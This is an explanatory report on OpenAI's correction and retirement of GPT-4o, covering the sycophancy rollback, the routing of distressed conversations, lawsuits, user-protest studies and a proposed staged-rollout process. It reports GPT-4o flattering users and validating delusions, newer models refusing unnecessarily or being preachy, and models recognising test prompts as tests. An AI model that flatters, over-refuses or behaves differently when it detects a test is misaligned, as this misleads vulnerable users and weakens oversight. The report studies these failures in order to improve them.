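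OpenAI chose to rely on good test results over a few testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because it mostly measured whether people liked the replies and kept using the product. A person who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant will give that reply a thumbs-up.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was also worrying because the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy.

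### The rollback

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle, and its release notes did not describe the changes in enough detail. It explained the problem only afterward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

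The rollback was the easiest of the corrections because the old version still existed and the new one had been live for only a few days, so few people could have come to depend on it. It ended the worst of the flattery, but nobody has published an estimate of how many people the flattery had already harmed.

GPT-4o still flattered users after the rollback. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, three months after returning GPT-4o to its older, "more balanced" behavior, it described the new model as less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

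### Replacement by GPT-5

OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from the app the same day. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The launch therefore corrected the model's values as well as improving its abilities, and users could not get the new abilities while keeping GPT-4o's manner.

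OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move important work, such as generating creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

Only subscribers could therefore undo the correction, though paying for ChatGPT does not make anyone less susceptible to flattery. If OpenAI's comparison is right, subscribers who returned to GPT-4o also lost the improvement in how the model handled emergencies. OpenAI had reduced the harm to users who depended on GPT-4o by accepting more harm from poorly handled emergencies, at least until it found a way to treat emergencies separately.

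### Routing sensitive conversations

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at more length before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

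Later that month, some people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to their complaints in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. He said OpenAI had started testing the router, which could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Those topics include far more than acute distress. The router judged each message separately, and the switch was temporary.

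Suppose a woman has talked to GPT-4o every evening since her father died. When she mentions his birthday, GPT-5 writes the next reply, which is more careful in tone and suggests that she talk to a friend. GPT-4o returns two messages later. The switch may have helped her if she was in danger, but if she was only sad, she lost the model she had chosen just when she most wanted it.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid because emergencies make up a small share of messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A router that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would also switch about 1,000 ordinary messages, so more than nine in ten of its interventions would be unnecessary. OpenAI has not published its router's error rates.

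The router did not change GPT-4o itself, and people could still use the model for other things. But the September 2 announcement offered users no way to opt out and did not name GPT-4o, so many of those affected probably learned of the change when a reply sounded wrong.

### OpenAI's figures on distress and emotional reliance

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often people show signs of distress or heavy attachment in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It also had psychiatrists and psychologists compare replies from GPT-4o with replies from a newly updated GPT-5:

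| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Drop in undesired replies, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 677 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 630 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 507 |

The two shares cover every ChatGPT model. OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.15% of that would be about a million people showing possible signs of heightened attachment each week. The figure does not show how many of them were using GPT-4o. One person can appear in more than one row, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the estimates a lot.

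The comparisons come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they do not show how often the models reply badly in ordinary use. They also give only relative changes, because OpenAI did not publish the counts. If GPT-4o had given 50 undesired replies to 100 attached users, for example, a 42% drop would leave 29. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the replies, so they often disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable.

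In OpenAI's automatic tests, much of the improvement came after the August launch. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version. OpenAI had therefore moved people off GPT-4o that summer to a model that still failed half of these tests. Some of the later gain may be narrower than it looks, because OpenAI used the same written descriptions of good behavior to teach the model and to track its performance.

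### Withdrawal in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said it was removing the model because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had improvements that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention sycophancy or any danger from the model.

The 0.1% figure is a limited measure of the model's appeal. OpenAI appears to have counted all ChatGPT users, including people with free accounts, who had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August. If one user in 20 had a paid account, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. A daily figure also leaves out people who used the model only once or twice a week. Even so, 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day.

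This number cannot be combined with the 0.15% of weekly users who showed signs of heightened attachment, because it counts people by the model they picked, while the 0.15% counts them by what they wrote, over a different period. Neither figure shows how many GPT-4o users were attached to the model.

Individual users had 15 days to prepare. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o for seven more weeks, until April 3, inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions.

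OpenAI also said in the announcement that nothing was changing in the API "at this time". The dated snapshots of GPT-4o did stay available, but OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on February 17, under an earlier notice. This alias pointed to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had continued to retrain through 2025. The remaining snapshots all dated from 2024, and OpenAI never released a snapshot of the later version. Anyone who moved to the API to keep the GPT-4o they knew could get only an older version. Researchers can also no longer test how the later version answered delusional or grieving users.

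OpenAI reversed its August 2025 removal of GPT-4o within days, but it did not reverse the 2026 removal. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) had predicted that this removal would probably be permanent.

OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users, but it did not estimate how much harm the withdrawal would cause or prevent. The withdrawal probably protected users less than the clinicians' ratings suggest, because the router was already sending some of the riskiest messages to other models. It did protect people whose messages the router missed, such as someone whose delusion sounded like an ordinary business idea, but it also took GPT-4o away from people the model had never put at risk.

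### Warmth as a setting

OpenAI offered settings in its newer models for users who missed GPT-4o's manner. Users could choose a base style, such as Friendly, and separately adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. The company also said it had improved the default personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and their help with creative ideas.

Settings let people who want a warmer model have one without making it warmer for everybody. They could also separate tone from agreement, which GPT-4o's training had mixed together. If a user shares a poem, a friendly model can praise one image and still point out that the last verse doesn't work. It is less clear whether models do this in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them agree with false beliefs more often. A setting may not have the same effect as retraining, but OpenAI's announcement included no test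 of whether GPT-5.2 flattered people more at its warmest setting.

No setting brings back a particular character. A user who sets warmth to the maximum gets a warmer GPT-5.2, but its jokes, habits and ideas about a half-finished novel still differ from GPT-4o's.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its newer models still refused some requests unnecessarily and could be too cautious or preachy. So at least some people who preferred GPT-4o were complaining about real faults in its successors, which a warmer tone would not fix.

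### The lawsuits

While some users were asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, others were suing the company over it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued on August 26, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that they claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI denied in November that ChatGPT caused his death. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

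Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025, four over people who had died and three from people suing over harm to themselves. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). In court papers, they attributed users' dependence to a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, flattery that mirrored the user's emotions, and constant availability.

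Two more suits, one in state court and one in federal court, concern Suzanne Adams, whose son, a former tech worker named Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The suits allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him and, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports, convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the federal case but did not decide who is right, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

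Most of the state cases are now being handled together. On February 3, 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined 12 suits into one proceeding in San Francisco and paused them until a judge took charge. OpenAI supported this, but the Raine family and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. According to the *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, the suits share the allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product.

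By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service. If the court agrees, the rules on defective products would not apply, and the families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

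One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that his father believes conversations with ChatGPT about ancient philosophy persuaded Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. According to the complaint, Mathias began telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in late March 2026 and died in April. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February, so he was probably talking to a later model. If the allegations are true, withdrawing GPT-4o did not end the kind of harm that the earlier suits describe.

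The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe and of mishandling children's data. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

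These are allegations, and the two sides quote different parts of the same chats. A chatbot can tell someone to seek help 100 times and still encourage them at other moments. Chat records can show what a model wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. The lawsuits also cannot establish how common such harm was. But they indicate how serious the harm from leaving a flaw in place might be, and that has to be weighed against the distress of people who lost the model.

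The litigation also makes OpenAI's silence about safety in January 2026 hard to interpret. A company being sued over claims that a model was dangerous has an obvious reason not to call it dangerous when withdrawing it.

### Was devotion to GPT-4o a symptom of its flaw?

The Decoder connected users' attachment to GPT-4o with its "complacent, people-pleasing communication style". On this view, the flaw caused the protests against the model's removal, so they were no reason to keep it. OpenAI had rewarded the April 2025 version for replies that people liked, and flattery is an easy way to produce such replies. People would then defend the model whether or not it was good for them, just as testers in the A/B test had approved of a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

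Research on heavy users gives this view some support. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes how OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, and their conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names. But people who are already lonely or unwell may use it more, so the pattern does not show that heavy use harmed them.

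The opposing argument is that this dismisses people who had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o. A novelist might have found that it suggested better plot turns, or a user with a stammer might have practiced phone calls with it because it was patient. OpenAI evidently took such reasons seriously, since it restored the model partly for creative work and spent months trying to give its successors similar strengths. A company that treats every complaint as a symptom also loses its best source of information about what a correction has broken. The experiments on sycophancy training showed that a less agreeable model can become worse at accepting good evidence, and users may notice this before the company's tests detect it.

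Users' devotion to a model is only weak evidence that it flatters them if models without that flaw often inspire devotion too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of popular models that flatter people gain devoted users, and so do 60% of popular models that are warm but honest. Someone who thought a model was equally likely to be either kind should, on learning that it has devoted users, raise the probability that it flatters from 50% to only about 57%. The gap between the two rates would have to be much larger for devotion alone to settle the matter. The model's replies are better evidence, and the clinicians' ratings of them count against GPT-4o in conversations with people in distress, though not as a partner for writing fiction.

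Between September 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI in effect treated novel writing and emotional support differently. Subscribers could keep using GPT-4o for their novels, while the router sent some emotional conversations to other models. This angered people who wanted GPT-4o for emotional support, and it cost money to maintain, but novelists did not have to give up the model to protect other users.

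## What GPT-4o's users said they had lost

People who wanted GPT-4o back posted on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Some wrote that they had lost a work tool, and others that they had lost a friend. Many were angry that OpenAI had given them no say.

### The first nine days

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, by Huiqian Lai, covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025, the period in which OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then brought it back. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten kinds of reliance it expressed. About 13% of the posts expressed instrumental dependence, 27% relational attachment and 6% both. More than half expressed none of the ten kinds.

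One user had a ChatGPT companion named Rui. The user could still use ChatGPT after it switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others did not tie their companion so closely to one model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum about AI companions, quotes a user who believed that careful preparation had kept them and their companion together through the switch.

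The 13% of posts that Lai classed as instrumental include those about feeling understood, respected or more confident, which made up 9.6% of all posts. Only 3.7% of all posts mentioned productivity or automated tasks. The 27% leaves out posts that treated the model as more than a tool without calling it a companion. Including them would raise the share of posts showing some emotional bond to over a third.

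A few people wrote much of this material. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them.

### Anger at losing a choice

Dependence alone does not explain why people organized a protest, since they could have grieved in private or moved to another company's model. Lai points to *psychological reactance*, the resistance people feel when someone takes away a choice they thought was theirs. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." According to the theory, which dates from the 1960s, people resist a restriction more when someone openly imposes it than when it comes about without anyone forcing it on them.

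If reactance drove the protest, posts that complained of a lost choice should have demanded rights more often than other posts. Lai tested this by searching the posts for two lists of phrases, one signaling a lost choice (such as "suddenly changed" and "forced") and one signaling a protest about rights (such as "democracy" and "consent"). Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a lost choice and 14.9% of the others, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68).

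A third list covered the language of grief, betrayal and friendship. Such language appeared in 19.3% of the posts about a lost choice and 13.4% of the others, a ratio of 1.44. The interval runs from 0.91 to 2.28 and so includes 1, which would mean no link, so chance could explain the difference. Lai concludes that losing a choice led people to demand their rights and did not simply deepen their grief. However, the interval for grief also includes 1.85, the ratio for rights, so these data do not establish that the link with grief is weaker than the link with rights.

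Of the 31 posts that used coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (51.6%) also demanded rights, compared with about 15% of posts with milder complaints or none. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 35% and 68%, even if a different person wrote each one. Lai calls the result suggestive.

The word lists also limit the test because they share some vocabulary. "Removed without consent" counts as a sign of a lost choice, and "consent" counts as a sign of a demand for rights. Lai tried to keep the lists separate, but the overlap may still explain part of the association. The list for lost choice also flagged only about 80 posts, while the study's accuracy figures imply that human readers found the complaint in about 670, or 45% of the total. Most posts about a lost choice therefore ended up in the comparison group. The 45% is better evidence than the risk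 ratio that choice mattered to these users, although it cannot show that losing a choice caused the protest.

### Eight months of posts

Yiwen Wu, an independent researcher, followed the hashtag for much longer in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, published in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026, and classified them with GPT-4o mini. After Wu excluded posts that were too vague, 57,419 remained.

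About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing a change to it. A post could count toward two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public or ethical values | 25.2% |
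| Personalized help and a history of working together | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

Users often relied on GPT-4o both practically and emotionally. Of the posts that cited personalized help, 63% also cited trust or a relationship. In Lai's sample, about half of the posts that showed instrumental dependence also showed relational attachment. Many users would therefore fit both groups if a company tried to separate those who need a tool from those who want a friend.

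The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because the table leaves out posts that gave no reason. About 15% of all the posts Wu could classify cited trust or a relationship, while 27% of Lai's sample expressed attachment. Lai counted any expression of attachment, but Wu counted it only when the writer used it as an argument for keeping the model, so Wu's lower figure does not mean that attachment faded. The figures for practical help are closer, at 4.5% in Wu's sample and 3.7% in Lai's.

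Wu also recorded what people asked for. About 48% of the posts made a specific demand, and a post could again count in more than one row:

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself, respond to users and take responsibility | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behavior, including routing | 20.8% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 19.8% |
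| Stop stigmatizing GPT-4o's users | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12.2% |
| Make transitions fairer, with more notice or better replacements | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 3.5% |
| Other | 1.4% |
| Compensate users or provide another remedy | 1.1% |

Wu counted more demands for accountability than for GPT-4o itself, partly because a hashtag alone did not count as a demand. A post asking OpenAI to explain its router and ending with #keep4o therefore counted only as a call for accountability, although its writer probably wanted GPT-4o as well. Accountability is also a broad category that covers disclosure, explanations, replies to users and responsibility for harm. Timing probably mattered too, because subscribers could still use GPT-4o for most of the eight months and so had more reason to complain about the router and OpenAI's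 communication than to ask for the model back.

The order could also be wrong, because the gap is only four percentage points and Wu has not finished checking the classifications. So far, one person and five AI models have separately classified 200 posts by reason. For the six main reasons, the person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not yet run the same checks on demands or on each post's main subject.

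Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another model. Wu infers from this and from the many complaints that nothing could replace GPT-4o that users doubted any replacement was possible. But people who found a model they liked had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. Others were looking for substitutes. Days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people who were making their own.

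Posting peaked around the removal in February 2026, even though users had 15 days' notice. The notice may still have helped some of them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. A warning can make a loss easier to bear while leaving people just as angry that someone else made the decision, as reactance would predict. But the February removal was also final, which is another reason it would provoke more posts than the one in August.

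### Japanese and English posts

Reactions also differed by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, nearly all from X. Of the Japanese posts, 78% expressed emotional attachment, such as calling GPT-4o a trusted partner, compared with 38% of the English ones. English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company.

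Naito attributes the gap to culture, drawing on research that people in East Asia tend to define themselves more by their relationships and people in the West more by their independence. The study did not test this explanation. The two groups may also have differed in age, in how they used ChatGPT, or in what people usually write about on X in each language.

The true gap may be smaller than 40 points. Naito and GPT-5 each classified the 150 posts and disagreed on 27, which Naito decided alone. Ambiguous posts went into the category with the stronger emotional tone. Posts with an ambiguous tone were more common in Japanese, so this rule probably raised the Japanese figure, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap. A company that judged the reaction only from English posts could therefore underestimate how attached its users are elsewhere.

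### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many users said that GPT-4o's successors were cold or had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. A clinical psychologist designed the conversations, with ten user messages each. The researchers ran each conversation five times through the API with GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5.

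An AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures, taking the earlier conversation into account. For empathy, it looked at whether the reply recognized the user's feelings, reflected them back and treated them as valid. These are the average scores for the three measures that matter most here:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
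| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance. The other two were not, and they went in opposite directions.

GPT-4o sometimes failed badly at recognizing a crisis, which its overall average doesn't show. In a conversation with a 17-year-old in acute distress who had a history of self-harm, its average score fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the AI, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message as the signs of distress accumulated, while GPT-5-mini's barely fell. A user in such a conversation might feel understood by GPT-4o without knowing that it had missed the danger.

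GPT-5-mini gave advice more readily than GPT-4o, including advice that only professionals should give under the scoring rules. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, while GPT-4o scored 9.68. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's tendency to send people to a doctor may have felt caring. They attribute its appeal mainly to its inconsistency, which they say occasionally produced an unusually moving reply that people remembered. But they did not ask users what they remembered, and GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's and less than o4-mini's.

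The test also differed from what most protesters had experienced. They had moved from GPT-4o in ChatGPT, often with months of saved conversations, to the full GPT-5, whereas the test used GPT-5-mini and conversations with no earlier history. All three models were also told to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in how warm they are by default. The average empathy scores were all close to 9, which left little room for one model to stand out. Nobody checked the scores against human ratings, and the AI judge is a product of the first author's company.

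An AI judge can favor one model's empathy more consistently than people do. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of texts by GPT-5 and GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-5 for empathy in 68.6% of their judgments, but one of them preferred GPT-4o on four of the six qualities they rated. An AI judge chose GPT-5 at least 90% of the time on every quality. If Keeman and Keeman's judge has a similar bias, it could miss what a minority of users valued in GPT-4o.

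*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) offers only weak evidence for the complaints. It reports a warmth score of zero for GPT-5 and presents this as objective support for what users had noticed. But GPT-5's replies in that test had an average length of 8, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o. Replies that short contain almost nothing to score, so the zero may reflect a fault in the test setup.

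Keeman and Keeman's results count against the simplest complaint, that newer models stopped acknowledging people's feelings. But they don't show that users imagined the change, because replies can become shorter, less playful or less admiring and still get the same empathy score. Suppose someone shares a plan to quit their job and open a café. GPT-4o might call the idea brave and inspiring, while a newer model might say it understands how draining the job has become, then ask how long their savings would last. Both replies show empathy, but a person used to the first may find the second cold. A user's report of coldness is good evidence that the conversation changed for them, but it doesn't show whether the model lost warmth or stopped flattering them.

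### People who did not post

Like the Replika forums, #keep4o attracted people with strong feelings, so it cannot show how common the harm was. Wu's 6,270 accounts would represent about 12,500 people if half of those hurt by the changes posted under #keep4o, and more than 600,000 if only one in 100 did. The posts don't show which figure is closer, and not everyone who joined the campaign was seriously harmed.

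Users also reported both kinds of loss outside the hashtag campaign. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used language models to analyze 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI. After GPT-5's release, the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5, the worst reception of any OpenAI release they studied. People complained about losing a companion and about broken writing and coding routines.

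However, anger after a release does not always come from attachment. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found an even larger rise in negative posts after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, mostly because heavy demand caused errors and downtime.

Other people liked the change. In *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, Lin (2025) read reactions on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu in the first week and noted that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable, but did not count them. Some of GPT-5's supporters dismissed the critics as lonely people who did no real work with ChatGPT, which may have discouraged others from describing what they had lost.

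The posts are also weak evidence of how long the distress lasted. On Reddit, complaints about the forced switch declined after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, although Rahimzadeh and colleagues say that anger subsided more than enthusiasm returned. Subscribers also had GPT-4o back by then, so the decline does not show that people had adapted to losing it. Rahimzadeh and colleagues' data end in December 2025, before the final removal. In Wu's data, which run to the end of March 2026, posting fell again after the February peak, but people who stopped posting may have recovered, found another model or given up hope.

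### A survey by campaigners

*GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) included direct questions about harm and received 645 usable responses. Many respondents had a disability or a health condition, and 65% of GPT-4o users in that group called the model a significant or essential aid. Among all respondents still using GPT-4o, 47% said they had gone without support they needed at a critical moment because of concern about the router.

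These percentages describe the campaign's supporters, not GPT-4o's users in general. Duchesne and Xu recruited people through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and told them their answers would support advocacy. People who had moved happily to GPT-5 were unlikely to see the invitation. Both researchers disclose that they belong to the campaign and rely on GPT-4o themselves, and they warn readers not to generalize from the sample.

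Selection also affects the survey's claim that GPT-4o was irreplaceable. About 90% of current users with conditions had looked for an alternative, and 95% of those said they had found nothing adequate. But anyone who had found a good replacement would probably have stopped using GPT-4o and so not been asked this question. Among former users who had relied on the model mainly for accessibility, about a third had found a suitable alternative.

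In December, the survey asked people to rate their lives before GPT-4o, while they had stable access to it, and after the first removal in August. Respondents with conditions remembered a rise of about four points on a ten-point scale and then an equal fall. People fighting to save a model may remember both changes as larger than they were. Most of them could also still use GPT-4o for part of the period after the first removal, so the fall cannot measure the effect of losing it completely.

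Duchesne and Xu compare the size of the benefit they found with that of antidepressants. But their figure shows only that people who relied more on GPT-4o also remembered a greater improvement in their lives. Researchers can tell whether an antidepressant caused an improvement because trials randomly assign people to the drug or a placebo. No statistical adjustment of the survey could show whether GPT-4o caused the improvement its users remembered.

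The survey is more useful for identifying the kinds of help people might lose. Of 78 autistic users, 90% said that GPT-4o's stable, predictable patterns helped them process information or deal with other people. The question offered no option for a small benefit, so the percentage may be too high, but the need is specific enough for a company to investigate. A more capable model might still fail to meet that need if its manner kept changing.

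A follow-up survey received responses from 110 people who used GPT-4o as an aid for a disability or condition, about half of those invited. They answered between February 2 and 6, a week before the final removal, so they could describe only what they expected to lose. None of these studies surveyed a random sample of GPT-4o's users before the removal and again afterward.

### Users who may have been better off

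Some people may have benefited from losing GPT-4o, for instance by spending less time with a chatbot and more with friends. They would be unlikely to post under #keep4o, and some might not connect the improvement with the change.

In a partly comparable experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without all AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, and the difference remained two weeks after people had started using AI again.

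This makes it plausible that some of GPT-4o's heaviest users would have been less lonely without it. But the participants had agreed to stop and knew they could return to the same assistants. They also gave up every assistant, while GPT-4o's users lost one model and could talk to its successors just as much.

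## How a lab could stage a correction of a model's values

A lab that corrects a deployed model has to protect both the people the flaw is hurting and the people who will be hurt by losing the old behavior. It can serve both groups better by separating an emergency fix, which may take hours, from the permanent correction, which can take weeks. The lab can then make the permanent correction through a *staged rollout*, releasing the change to successively larger groups, with checks and the option to revert at each step.

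OpenAI already uses some of the steps below. The others are proposals, as are most of the tests.

| Step | Status | Test before moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the flaw's severity | Proposal | Reviewers agree on a grade and a deadline | Change the grade as reports come in |
| List what should change and what should stay | Partly in use | People who depend on the model have added to the list | Amend the list |
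| Replay past or invented conversations | In use | The new version reaches the pass mark on both lists | Retrain |
| Test with dependent users | Proposal | Participants can still do what they relied on the model for | Return them to the old version |
| Offer an opt-in preview | Promised by OpenAI for some updates | Reports reveal no new kind of failure | Users switch back themselves |
| Release to a small share of users | In use | Harm is no more common than in a comparison group | Return the group to the old version |
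| Switch the default, with legacy access until a fixed date | In use, sometimes without a date | People still on the old version have had help to move | Restore the old default |
| Retire the old version | In use | Exports work and researchers can still study the model | Serve the stored weights again |

### Grading the flaw and listing what to keep

The lab would grade a flaw by how badly it hurts people, how many it affects, whether they can recover, and whether they can notice it. Most people notice long-winded answers and skim them, but a person with a delusion is unlikely to notice that the model is wrong to agree with them.

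A wordy model would get the lowest grade, and the lab would go through every step at an ordinary pace. A model that praises weak business plans might get a middle grade, which would keep every step but set a 60-day deadline. If a model encouraged suicide, the lab would block or reroute those conversations the same day, skip the preview, and release a correction as soon as it had tested one.

OpenAI has twice made a quick fix before a permanent one. In April 2025 it edited GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling the model back. That September it began routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and on October 3 it released a retrained GPT-5 Instant that handled distress as well as the reasoning models, so the router could use the faster model instead. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the retraining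 and reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI announced the release and began it on the same day. Few people would have come to depend on a bad reply in a crisis, so there was little reason to wait.

After grading the flaw, the lab lists the behaviors it wants to change and the ones it wants to keep. OpenAI's Model Spec covers part of this list. In October 2025, for example, the company added a section discouraging replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. But the Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants, so a lab also needs to ask people which existing behaviors they rely on. A novelist might name the model's willingness to write cruel characters, and an autistic user might name its predictable phrasing.

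The lab should set its pass marks before it sees any results. It might require honest replies to 90% of the prompts that used to produce flattery, and good replies to 98% of the prompts that the old version handled well. A new version that scored 70% and 92% would go back for more training, no matter how much its average score had improved.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI now tests new models on conversations that people have already had. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the method. The company takes a recent ChatGPT conversation, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count the bad replies. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, after removing identifying details.

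Replay has an advantage over invented test prompts, which models often recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 classified almost all of the examples in traditional test sets as tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations, about the same rate as for real traffic.

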